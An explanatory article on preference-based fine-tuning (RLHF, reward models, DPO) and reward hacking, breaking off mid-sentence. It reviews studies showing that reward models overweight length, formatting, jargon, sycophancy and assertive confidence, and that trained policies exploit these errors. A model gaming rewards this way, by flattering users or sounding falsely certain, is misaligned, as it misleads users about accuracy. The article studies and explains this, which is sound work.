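# Reward hacking in preference-based fine-tuning, and how hard it is to tell what users want from what training produced

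## How preference-based fine-tuning works

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model using judgements about which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI described as crucial to the first ChatGPT in 2022. Preference-based fine-tuning follows pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text.

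A pretrained model does little but continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. That training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue next-word prediction on carefully written questions and answers. Preference-based training starts from the resulting model, which answers questions reliably.

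In reinforcement learning, a policy is whatever selects the actions. In preference-based fine-tuning, the actions are words, so the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The base policy is the model before preference-based training begins.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a user asks a factual question and adds "I think the answer is X", but X is wrong. The base policy writes two answers, one that begins "You're right" and builds on X, and another that says X is wrong and gives the correct answer. A rater reads both and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the pick make one item of preference data. Developers ask for comparisons partly for convenience. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

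Raters can often record how strongly they favour one answer over another, for example on the five- and eight-point scales Lambert describes. But developers commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

The next step turns many such choices into a reward model, which gives any single answer a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one added layer that outputs a number, written r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links these scores to the choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores:

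P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With y_w for the answer that won and y_l for the one that lost, it minimises this loss over the data:

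loss = −(average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)))

If the rater picked "You're right" and the reward model scores it one point higher than the other response, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the reward model scores it one point lower, the pair adds 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards the rater's order. The truth of X can affect the scores only through the raters' choices, because the loss calculation doesn't include it.

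Because the loss contains only differences, the data cannot settle the absolute level of the scores. Add to every answer's score an amount f(x) that depends on the prompt alone:

(r(x, y₁) + f(x)) − (r(x, y₂) + f(x)) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the reward model's predicted choices unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, and the choices provide no basis for comparing scores across prompts. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, but this is a convention that adds no information.

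### From scores to a trained policy

The reward model now stands in for the rater. The policy writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of the words in high-scoring answers. Developers also hold the policy close to where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt as

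maximise over π: (average of r(x, y) for answers y drawn from π) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where π is the policy in training and π_base the base policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, draw answers from the new policy, take for each the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy, and average. The result is zero when the two policies are identical. It grows large when the new policy often gives answers that the base policy almost never gave.

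According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy producing the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The number β sets the balance. A larger β shrinks the penalty and lets the policy go further after reward, so a larger β means more optimisation pressure. (Many texts, Lambert's and that of Rafailov and colleagues among them, multiply the penalty by β itself, and there a larger β means less pressure.) The objective has an exact solution:

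π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Under the ideal policy, an answer's probability is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its score, divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same amount, so the arbitrary level of the scores doesn't affect the ideal policy either.

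An invented example shows the effect of β. The prompt has only the two answers above, the base policy produces "You're right" 30% of the time, and the reward model scores that answer one point higher than the correction. The ideal policy then produces "You're right" 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. Real training only approximates this. Shapira and colleagues note that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, comes near the formula when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

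### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

A reward model can also steer answers without any change to the policy. In best-of-N, the system draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Here N plays the role of β, since a larger N is more likely to include rare, very high-scoring answers. If the reward model always scores "You're right" above the correction, then with the same invented figures, best-of-4 returns "You're right" 76% of the time, because that is how often at least one of the four draws contains it.

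Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the opposite course and drops the separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π_β(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + (1/β) log Z(x)

The last term would be very expensive to compute, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears as soon as the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the base policy:

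DPO loss = −(average of log σ((1/β) log(π(y_w | x) / π_base(y_w | x)) − (1/β) log(π(y_l | x) / π_base(y_l | x))))

Developers can minimise the DPO loss directly on the recorded pairs, without scoring fresh answers or using reinforcement learning. The method still involves an implied reward, which for each answer is (1/β) times the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised its probability. DPO fits these rewards to the same choices under the same Bradley–Terry assumption, so raters' habits can influence the model as they can with an explicit reward model.

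DPO's loss rewards a wider gap between the winning and losing answers. Lambert reports that training often lowers the probability of both, but lowers the loser's more. Some researchers suspect that this raises the probability of answers that aren't in the data. Lambert also notes that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, but that developers of leading models still widely use DPO-style methods because they are simple.

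### Who makes the judgements

In practice, the judgements come from several sources, not only from the single person reading two answers described so far. Lambert's book (September 2026 edition) describes these sources in some detail. He draws on work on open models and warns that much of what the large laboratories do is not public.

Professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models. A developer hires a data company, the two agree on detailed written instructions, and the company delivers the judgements in weekly batches. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks and estimates that a smaller one costs about $500,000. He leaves open whether the workers follow the instructions or their own values. He also asks whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers, a question he credits to the researcher John Schulman, since a rater who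 has just stated a belief in the prompt may favour an answer that agrees with it.

Users supply judgements too. Chat services show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers side by side and asked which is better. Some companies train on these signals, and others use them only to compare models. Lambert says how they are used depends on the application.

Language models make a growing share of the preference judgements. In the earliest documented large-scale case, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model reads two answers and selects the better one according to a written principle. Since late 2024, developers have also widely used rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. A judge model marks each answer against the list. Some recent data sets are built without judging individual pairs. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3,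 the developers took the "chosen" answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the "rejected" ones from a much smaller model in the same family.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while model-generated data has the reverse. He reports that academic studies find the two perform comparably, yet frontier laboratories still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. The rule is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and "low bias" is relative, since Lambert also lists sycophancy and a preference for long answers among the faults that human raters introduce.

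Some tasks do not require preferences because a program can check a mathematical answer or run code against tests. Reinforcement learning on such checks is a growing part of post-training. Reward models, judge models and automated tests are all graders, and a policy can learn to exploit any of them.

### What reward hacking is

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of the field, explains that a system can "game" a formal objective by finding a solution that satisfies it as written but not as its designer intended. The survey's example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. A second example is closer to preference data. An office ordinarily gets cleaner as the robot uses more bleach, so a designer rewards bleach use, and the robot pours bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a good measure of cleaning only until the robot optimised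 for it, an effect economists call Goodhart's law.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. The proxy reward is the one used in training, and the true reward expresses what the designer wants. The pair is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the average proxy reward but lowers the average true reward. In the paper's example, a house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each is worth the same. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, even though cleaning those two has twice the true reward. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, even though the proxy omits the kitchen.

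Such safe omissions are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. They concede that their definition is strict, since a pair counts as hackable if some change in policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, even though training may never find that change.

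*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking for proxies that correlate with the true reward under a base policy. Hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. This definition suits fine-tuning, which always has a base policy to compare with. However, it could exclude a chatbot that became far more useful overall but somewhat more willing to endorse mistakes, because its total true reward rose. Under the broader usage, in which reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting a gap between the reward and what it was meant to measure, the greater willingness to endorse mistakes does count.

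Reward hacking occurs when training leads a policy to exploit an error in the reward model; the error alone is not reward hacking. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats a wrongly high reward as the opportunity and "reward gaming" as its exploitation. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, likewise separate a reward model's faulty generalisation, such as overemphasis on length or style, from the policy's use of it. For example, if a reward model scores "You're right" one point too high, a comparison with careful human judgements can reveal the error before any policy has trained on the scores. The error leads to reward hacking when the extra point causes training to raise the policy's rate of agreement from 30% to 54%. The policy needs no plan to exploit the error, because the update rule makes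 high-scoring answers more probable.

### One reply, three explanations

Suppose a user writes "I think the answer is X" to the finished model, X is wrong, and the model replies "You're right". This is sycophancy, which means affirming the user's view instead of being accurate. Shapira and colleagues exclude cases in which the model would have made the same mistake without the user's hint, since those show only that it lacks the knowledge.

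A model's tendency to agree with users has three possible explanations, and more than one may apply to the same reply. The first is user preference, in which users want to hear that they are right, either in the moment or after reflection, and training has given them what they want. The second is system bias, in which the tendency comes from how developers built or instructed the model rather than from what users want. Its source could be the pretraining text, the choice of raters, the guidelines or the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation). The third is reward hacking, in which the reward model scores agreement higher than intended and training has taught the policy to exploit that error.

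## How a reward model learns to score surface features

A surface feature is a property of an answer, such as tone, length, layout or agreement with the user, that can change without affecting how correct or useful the answer is. Raters sometimes choose answers by these features because they cannot check the answers, are in a hurry or like the features. A reward model trained on their choices then often gives a feature more weight than the raters did, because the feature is easy to detect in text and correlates with being chosen.

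### When raters cannot check the answer

Take pairs in which one answer is wrong but confident and the other is correct but hedged. Raters can check a share p of these pairs, and whenever they can, they pick the correct answer. On the remaining pairs they go by tone and pick the confident answer 80% of the time. The confident wrong answer therefore wins with probability

P = 0.8 × (1 − p)

A reward model that fits these choices exactly has to express P as a difference between two scores. Reversing the logistic function gives the reward gap, which is the average score of answers that have a feature (here, confidence) minus the average score of answers that lack it:

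reward gap = log(P / (1 − P))

If raters can check 60% of the pairs, the confident wrong answer wins 32% of the time and the reward gap is −0.75, so the correct answer scores higher. If they can check only 20%, the wrong answer wins 64% of the time and the gap is +0.58. The gap changes sign when raters can check 37.5% of the pairs, where each answer wins half the time.

In both cases, the raters never pick an answer they know to be wrong, and only the difficulty of the questions differs. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not help, because a larger data set would only estimate the same +0.58 gap more precisely. A weaker habit of choosing confident answers would help. If raters who could not check chose the confident answer 60% of the time, the sign would flip only when p fell to about 0.17. These figures are invented, and the next section covers actual tests of hedged answers.

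### Hurry and liking

Raters have little time to check anything. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares two ways of collecting human judgements, the median comparison took 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 minutes for scoring with a rubric. The comparisons still recovered the quality order that the researchers had built into the answers much better than the rubric scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.15. But under one assumption about the role of length, about 66% of the raters' advantage over chance was associated with length. That doesn't prove they chose by length, since better answers can also be longer.

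Response times in *ResponseRank* (2025) suggest that raters skim or skip parts of longer texts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the conditions that push people towards superficial features. It adds that when an answer has both strengths and weaknesses, people judge it by whichever aspect stands out.

The resulting bias can be small across a whole data set. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that always preferring the longer answer reproduces 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models, and 57.7% in PRISM, a research data set. Choosing at random would reproduce 50%.

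*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length counted for more in people's ratings when the prompt was longer and when the topic was controversial. On controversial topics, relevance to the prompt also counted for less. As in the checking example, this may be because such answers are harder to judge. Another possible explanation, and a simpler one, is that people want a fuller answer to a long or controversial question.

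Raters can prefer a formatted answer because they like the formatting, even when the content is easy to check. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured length and formatting in about 50,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred answers and 31.7% of the others, and bold type in 7.6% and 4.5%. A user may well find a list easier to read, in which case a reward model that gives lists some credit has learned something true about that user. But the preference data don't show whether a rater liked the list or gave up on checking its contents.

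### The proposed audit of raters' states

A rater's condition on the day might also affect which answer they choose. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under sustained strain come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay practical advice. The public evidence of such strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it concerns people who compare chatbot answers.

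A large workforce would not necessarily remove the effect of strain on raters' judgements, because more data averages out random errors but not a consistent shift in one direction. If raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating answer, that answer's overall chance of being picked rises by 3 points, for example from 50% to 53%. A reward model that fits this example exactly raises the validating answer's score by about 0.12 relative to the other answer's.

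Shared working conditions also make raters' judgements less independent. If raters work in teams of 200 and judgements within a team correlate at 0.1, then 1,000 raters supply only about as much information as 48 independent raters. This correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes the shift harder to estimate. Raters who shift together still agree with each other, so a quality check that looks for disagreement would miss the shift.

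Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material. Outsiders cannot test this because the records are proprietary. The other four predictions concern finished models. The validating style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on factual ones. Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts. Affected models should validate more than they redirect, and on borderline safety prompts they should offer support more often than a formulaic refusal.

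The proposed audit uses 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral information and borderline safety. It samples at least five answers to each prompt from every model and measures features such as how early the first validating sentence appears. A planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B, only to test whether the measures are reliable. There are no results yet. Even a clear pattern in a model's answers could come from deliberate design or a system prompt, so attributing it to the raters' state would require data on the raters or a controlled experiment.

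### Why training exaggerates a slight preference

A reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss by using any property of the text that predicts the raters' choices. It needs knowledge of the subject to recognise correctness, but it can detect length, bold type and lists in text on any subject.

Ranking answers by reward exaggerates the preference further, even when the reward model has learned the probabilities correctly. Raters prefer the longer answer 57.1% of the time, so a model that had learned only this preference would score the longer answer 0.29 points higher. When two answers are otherwise equal, it would rank the longer one first every time, far more often than raters would.

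A reward model can favor a surface feature much more strongly than its training data does, as the open model FsfairX did with bold type. In its 700,000 training pairs, bold type appeared in 2.4% of preferred answers and 1.7% of rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the model on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except for the bold type, and the bold version won 95.5% of the time. Emojis were slightly rarer in preferred answers than in rejected ones (0.49% against 0.61%), and the version with emojis won only 15% of its comparisons.

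### Five features in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*

Comparing reward models with people directly requires pairs of answers that differ in one feature, and human judgements of the same pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected both for five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, defined as making many general claims instead of a few specific ones. For a question about the benefits of exercise, for instance, the plain answer mentions healthy blood pressure, while the jargon version uses the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis".

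The researchers used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as that modern art is just lazy. For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research, where a good answer has to be specific. GPT-4o wrote the answers and produced two versions of each, using the rewriting procedure described in the section on finding biases. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were paid online raters, except for the vagueness pairs, which three of the researchers judged because those required expertise.

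Four reward models scored the same pairs. They were built on different sizes of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, both open model families, and were all trained on Skywork, an open collection of roughly 77,000 preference pairs. Skew is how often the version with more of the feature scores higher, and miscalibration is how often the reward model and the human majority choose different versions. Average miscalibration was 39.4%, and it exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness.

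| Feature | Skew of reward models | Skew of people | Miscalibration after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | down 3.4 points |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | up from 12.6% to 17.3% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | down 17.1 points |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | down 22.8 points |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | up from 40.6% to 44.4% |

Structure is the exception. Reward models preferred the structured version almost every time, but so did people, and the two seldom disagreed, so a strong skew doesn't prove that a reward model is faulty. A reward model can also be as skewed as people are and still fail to match their choices. In the sycophancy test, reward models and people favoured the agreeable version at similar rates but disagreed on about 40% of the pairs, because they favoured it in different pairs. Three general-purpose models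 acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the agreeable version more often, about 75–85% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the table, where jargon was the only difference between the answers. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature makes it more noticeable, whereas in ordinary data it occurs together with other properties. If jargon tends to accompany expertise, for example, a reward model can easily attribute some of the raters' preference for expertise to the jargon.

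Over the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with being chosen by people and +0.36 with being chosen by a reward model. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the reward models' preferences as of people's, but the change of sign matters more than the ratio, because on average people mildly disliked the features that the reward models scored highly. Some of the +0.36 may reflect the effect of ranking described above, since the calculation records only which answer scored higher, not by how much.

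The researchers also tried to correct the reward models. For each feature, they took training pairs in which neither answer had it and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, so that only the rejected answer in each new pair had the feature. Fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, with some ordinary pairs mixed in for structure and jargon, cut average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%. It also cut the average difference between the reward models' skew and people's from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank the better answer first, hardly changed.

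The gains came almost entirely from jargon and vagueness, the only two features whose change in miscalibration is statistically distinguishable from zero with about 100 test pairs per feature. Miscalibration rose slightly for structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because the reward models had not favoured either feature more than people did. Training against a feature can therefore move a reward model away from its raters' preferences, and to know whether it will, a developer would first need to compare the model's preferences with theirs. The pairs were all single questions in English, so the results don't cover long conversations, where sycophancy may work differently.

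### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that a reward model tends to fit its training data by learning a simple rule about length and memorising the exceptions, rather than by learning when a longer answer is better and when a shorter one is.

The researchers trained the same small reward model, built on Llama 3.2 1B, on 25 random subsets of the same data, with each preference pair in 20 of the subsets. For each pair, they compared the average probability the model gave to the rater's choice when it had trained on the pair and when it had not. If the probability is high in both cases, the model predicts the choice from a general rule, but if it is high only when the model trained on the pair, the model has memorised it. They did this for the 58,000 pairs in PRISM and 137,000 from a second data set, Community, and used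 a regression to find which properties of the answers went with memorisation.

The general rules favoured longer and more complex answers, and answers that comply with a request over answers that refuse. The reward model had to memorise the pairs in which the rater had preferred a refusal or the simpler answer. In PRISM, many of the preferred answers in these pairs were brief, sometimes a single word. The memorised exceptions partly hide the general rules on the training data, but the reward model applies the rules without those exceptions to the new answers that a policy constantly produces during training.

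Some of what the reward models memorised had little to do with answers in general. In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses, and which model wrote a response was among the strongest predictors of memorisation. In Community, choices by people with at most secondary education stood out. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics, but almost all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

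Memorisation was also strongest for pairs where raters had a large preference for one answer, although these are easy cases that a general rule ought to cover without memorisation. This may be because training can keep lowering the loss on pairs the reward model already ranks correctly. Widening a correct lead from one point to three, for example, cuts a pair's loss from 0.31 to 0.05. The training objective for PRISM included the size of the raters' preference, which may have contributed, but the same pattern appeared in Community, where the objective did not include it.

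The reward models did not turn every suspect feature into a general rule. They were worse at predicting unseen choices when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question, whereas they would have been better at it if they had learned to favor such answers. These results are associations, because the study did not intervene inside the reward models to test whether a given property caused a given score. It also held out each pair only five times. A reduced version of the study with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

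### How few pairs it takes

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately introduced a format bias. They started with about 72,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a data set that GPT-4 had labelled, and deleted every example that contained the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the other was the same answer without it. After training a reward model on the mixture, they tested it on 200 further pairs whose answers differed only in that format. An unbiased reward model would favour each version half the time.

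Without any added pairs, the version with a list won 51% of the time. Adding about 100 list pairs (0.14%) raised this to 71.5%, and adding about 500 (0.7%) raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 61% with 0.14% added and to 88% with 0.7%.

The small batch of added pairs had its effect partly because the pairs differ only in format, so the reward model can fit them only by scoring format. The deletion step had also removed every example in which a list or bold type lost, and such examples are common in ordinary preference data. The experiment therefore shows how little data can create a format bias when nothing contradicts it, and an equally small batch might do less in an uncleaned data set. Before any pairs were added, the figure for bold type was already 57.5%. No bold text was left in the preference data, so the remaining preference for it presumably came from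 the underlying language model.

### Familiar writing styles

The reward models in PRISM were sensitive to which language model had written an answer. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect in five published reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and were trained with the same procedure, but start from different language models: Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The Llama version led the RewardBench 2 ranking when the paper was written. The fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI and also starts from Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth, from the OpenAssistant project, is older and weaker and uses DeBERTa, a different kind of language model.

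To measure style, the researchers computed each answer's log probability per byte under each of ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then subtracted the median for the other nine. A positive difference means that the answer is more typical of that model than of the rest. They then correlated this difference with the reward over 4,800 answers to real user prompts.

The average absolute correlation between style and reward was about 0.1 for each of the five reward models. For particular language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, with some styles gaining reward and others losing it. Style therefore accounts for about 1% of the variance in how a reward model ranks answers on average, and for 4–16% in the stronger cases. The old DeBERTa model was no worse than the new ones.

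It is hard to say how much of this is bias. Answers typical of a capable model may simply be better, and in PRISM the reward models' preferences among the 21 language models correlated with people's. Fein and colleagues acknowledge that the style signal is entangled with content, but they advise developers to consider it when choosing a reward model for a given policy, because a policy that writes in a favoured style could score well for the style alone.

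### What comes from pretraining

A reward model has leanings that no rater gave it, because it starts from a language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined these leanings in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by asking questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and having each reward model score every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. Earlier work had tested two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

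The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of such questions, using a standard psychological list that sorts words into agency (success, capability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect a consistent leaning.

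The same difference was already present in the language models before any reward training. Christian and colleagues treated the difference between the probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to each word as an implied reward, as in DPO. In all 21 pairs of models they tried, "Freedom" was more probable under Llama and "Love" under Gemma.

They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings. On the Skywork data, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. With a larger data set, roughly 100,000 preference pairs removed most of the gap, but did not close the gap between either model and a reward model built on Qwen. Another group's reward models still showed a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that group used a method designed to preserve the original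 model's language abilities, which may also preserve its leanings.

Value leanings inherited in this way are a system bias, although values are not surface features. If a finished model talks a lot about freedom, its developer cannot assume that the raters asked for it. It is less certain how much a leaning in one-word scores affects full-length answers. Christian and colleagues point to earlier tests with answers of up to nine tokens (words or word fragments), which showed the same qualitative pattern, but they call this evidence preliminary.

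## Why confident answers score well

An assistant's confidence is sometimes useful information. Suppose a user asks when several bridges opened. If the assistant gives a date directly when it is probably right and adds "I'm not sure" when it is probably wrong, the user knows which dates to check. Researchers call this match between expressed confidence and accuracy "calibration". If the assistant sounds certain about every date, its assertive tone is only a surface feature, like bold type. The assistant might also support a wrong date with an invented newspaper report of the opening ceremony, which makes the error harder to spot. A rater who doesn't know the dates may reward calibrated confidence, an assertive tone and persuasive detail alike.

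### When a hedge helps the reader

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a game around the decision a reader faces. A player sees a hard question about a capital city and an AI agent's answer, then either relies on the answer or looks it up later. Relying on a correct answer earns one point, relying on a wrong one loses a point, and looking it up scores zero, so relying is the better choice when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

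A hypothetical example with the same scoring shows when hedges are useful. An assistant answers 100 questions, gets 70 right and hedges 40 of its answers.

| Where the hedges fall | Direct answers right | Hedged answers right | Score if the reader relies on everything | Score if the reader looks up hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on errors | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 40 | 48 |
| Somewhat more often on errors | 48 of 60 | 22 of 40 | 40 | 36 |
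| At random | 42 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 40 | 24 |

When the hedges fall mostly on errors, the reader gains eight points by looking up the hedged answers. When 55% of the hedged answers are right, the reader loses four points by looking them up, even though the hedges carry some information. When the hedges are random, they carry no information, and the reader loses 16 points by looking up the hedged answers.

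If a wrong answer loses the reader three points instead of one, relying on an answer is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The hedges in the middle row then become valuable, because the reader scores 12 by looking up the hedged answers and −20 by relying on every answer.

People can learn to use hedges to decide which answers to rely on. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play 50 rounds with an agent that sounded sure when it was right and hedged when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, players relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones. In another version, the agent was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% of the time afterwards, although the agent was calibrated by then. When the agent instead hedged five correct answers early on, players recovered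 to 98%. False confidence did more lasting damage than needless hedging in this study, but that may not hold for other people or tasks, since the participants were Americans answering trivia questions and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth to exclude careless players.

Without feedback, participants relied on plain answers such as "It's Nouakchott" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on answers that began "I'm certain". So an assistant that never mentions uncertainty sounds confident by default.

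Hedges also need a shared meaning. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that people broadly agree on the probabilities that phrases such as "highly unlikely" stand for. Seven of the ten language models in the study interpreted such phrases much as people do, but the models' interpretations depended more than people's on whether the statement was true. This could matter when a language model judges hedged answers.

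### What raters miss in assertive text

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether an assertive tone hides errors from raters. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some under hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. Crowdworkers then marked the errors. The researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

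The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive text. They found more errors in the cautious text than in text written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. These comparisons depend on the researchers' own annotations, which they acknowledge are not strictly unbiased.

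Hosking and colleagues had separate groups of crowdworkers rate answers for overall quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Raters may reward an assertive tone, but good answers may also sound more assertive. The evidence that training increases assertiveness is only preliminary. Answers from Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than answers of the same rated quality from Command 52B, which its developer, Cohere, had fine-tuned on preference scores by a different method. The models differ in many other ways, and two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

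Zhou and colleagues looked for the same tendency in four preference data sets. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly rarer in preferred texts, at 2.72% against 2.95%. So raters did not favour emphatic confidence, and their dislike of hedges was mild.

The OpenAssistant reward model, trained on these data sets, penalized hedging much more than the raters did. When Zhou and colleagues tested it on questions about capital cities, answers that opened without any marker of confidence scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged answers implies that the plain one wins more than 99% of the time. In the raters' comparisons, hedged texts won only 9% less often than plain ones.

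### Reward for a high confidence score

Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole answers, so the content could change as well. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) kept the answers identical. The researchers made two copies of each answer they took from RewardBench, then added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the benchmark had marked the answer as good or bad. When the better of two different answers had the low score and the worse one had the high score, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores. The bias appeared both in ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and in the implied reward of a model trained with DPO.

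Leng and colleagues also asked language models to give a confidence score after answering questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The models' scores varied widely before preference-based training but were mostly near the top of the scale afterwards, whether training used PPO or DPO. Across six data sets, ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but made calibration worse.

The researchers proposed two repairs. One fine-tunes the reward model on copies of the same answer, so that a preferred answer scores higher with high stated confidence and a rejected answer scores higher with low stated confidence. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training:

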